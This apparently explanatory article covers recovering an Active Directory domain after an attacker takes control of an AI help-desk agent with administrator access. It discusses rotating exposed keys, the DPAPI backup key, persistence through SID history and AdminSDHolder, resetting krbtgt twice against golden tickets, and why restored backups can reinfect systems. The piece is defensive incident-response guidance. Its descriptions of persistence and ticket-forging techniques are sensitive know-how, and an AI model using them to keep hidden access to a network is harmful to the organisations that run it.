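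The company has to replace every key and password the agent could read, even if the logs don't show it using them. On a developer's machine, that may include keys in any file. Staff should create the replacements on a clean computer and remove the old keys from every server that accepts them.

Replacing a key doesn't always end the damage. Windows encrypts saved passwords and other secrets with a feature called DPAPI, and Active Directory holds a backup key that can decrypt them. An attacker who has stolen this key still has it after the domain controllers are restored, and the SANS Institute warns that they may be able to decrypt sensitive data for years.

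Investigators should next look for every way back in that the attacker may have created. These include new accounts, group members and administrator roles, and new owners or secrets on applications. They should also check the sign-in rules and the agent's instructions and memory. Comparing the directory with a copy from before the attack can reveal changes that are missing from the logs.

Petri's *Cloud Isolation for Active Directory Forest Recovery* lists less obvious hiding places. One is SID history, which lets an account keep an older account's access. An attacker could add an administrator's identifier there to gain that administrator's access. Another is the AdminSDHolder template. If the attacker has changed it, the hourly repair will undo any corrections staff make to individual protected accounts.

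### Resetting krbtgt twice

Active Directory uses Kerberos to sign people in. A user first receives a ticket-granting ticket, then presents it to get access to each service. The domain controllers encrypt this first ticket with a key derived from the password of an account called krbtgt. An attacker who steals the key can forge a ticket, known as a golden ticket, for any user, including an administrator. Changing the administrator's password doesn't stop the forged ticket from working.

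Staff have to reset the krbtgt password twice because Active Directory stores the two most recent passwords. After the first reset, the password behind a stolen key is still stored, so the key can still work. The second reset removes that password. CISA's *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice* (2025) recommends this procedure to end golden ticket attacks.

Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a ten-hour wait between the resets, because tickets last that long by default. A company that has set a longer ticket lifetime must wait longer. The wait also gives the first new password time to reach every domain controller. Even so, the resets can force applications to sign in again, and some computers that don't run Windows may be unable to get new tickets until the old ones expire.

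The stolen key may keep working during the ten-hour wait, so staff have to keep the attacker off the network by other means. An attacker who still controls a domain controller can steal the new key, which makes both resets useless.

### Why a backup can bring the attacker back

If investigators can't be confident they have found every change, the company may have to restore the directory from a backup. According to Microsoft, a more recent backup recovers more useful data but may also bring back dangerous data.

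Suppose an attacker adds an administrator account on 1 June and the company notices on 20 June. A backup from 17 June contains the attacker's account. One from 30 May does not, but it lacks three weeks of legitimate changes, such as accounts for new employees. Restoring it may also bring back the agent's excessive permissions and old passwords that the attacker has stolen.

Restoring a clean backup is therefore only part of the recovery. Microsoft tells administrators recovering from a compromise to replace the passwords of privileged accounts, complete the krbtgt procedure and replace the passwords that Active Directory automatically creates for group managed service accounts. If the attacker may have taken over ordinary accounts, every user in the domain needs a new password. Administrators should change the privileged passwords before they add more domain controllers.

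Companies that restored compromised directories often reinfected themselves, according to the technology news site Petri, which recommends checking each restored part before connecting it to working systems. The checks are easier on a separate network, where an attacker can't use any access that the backup restored.

### Confidence and real recovery times

Only 32% of organisations in the Semperis survey were very confident they could regain control after an agent exposed an administrator's credentials. The survey did not test their ability to do so. Semperis believes organisations routinely overestimate their ability to recover, especially when they have configured their backups badly or never tested them from start to finish.

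Recovering an Active Directory forest (a group of linked domains) by hand takes an average of 21 days, according to the best available figure. Semperis' *What to Watch for When Using the Microsoft Active Directory Forest Recovery Guide* attributes it to the research firm Forrester. Semperis sells a faster alternative, so it has a reason to publicise a long recovery time. Marks and Spencer also needed weeks to resume online orders after its 2025 attack, though that involved more than restoring a directory.

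Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* warns that organisations' incident plans often cover the first response but omit recovery from an attack on the whole computing infrastructure.

A company can test its recovery plan on an isolated copy of its directory. Testers would start with control of the help-desk agent, add an administrator account, add a secret to an application, and steal the krbtgt key. The recovery team would then try to remove them without knowing what they had done. The company should measure how long this takes and check whether the testers can still get in afterwards.
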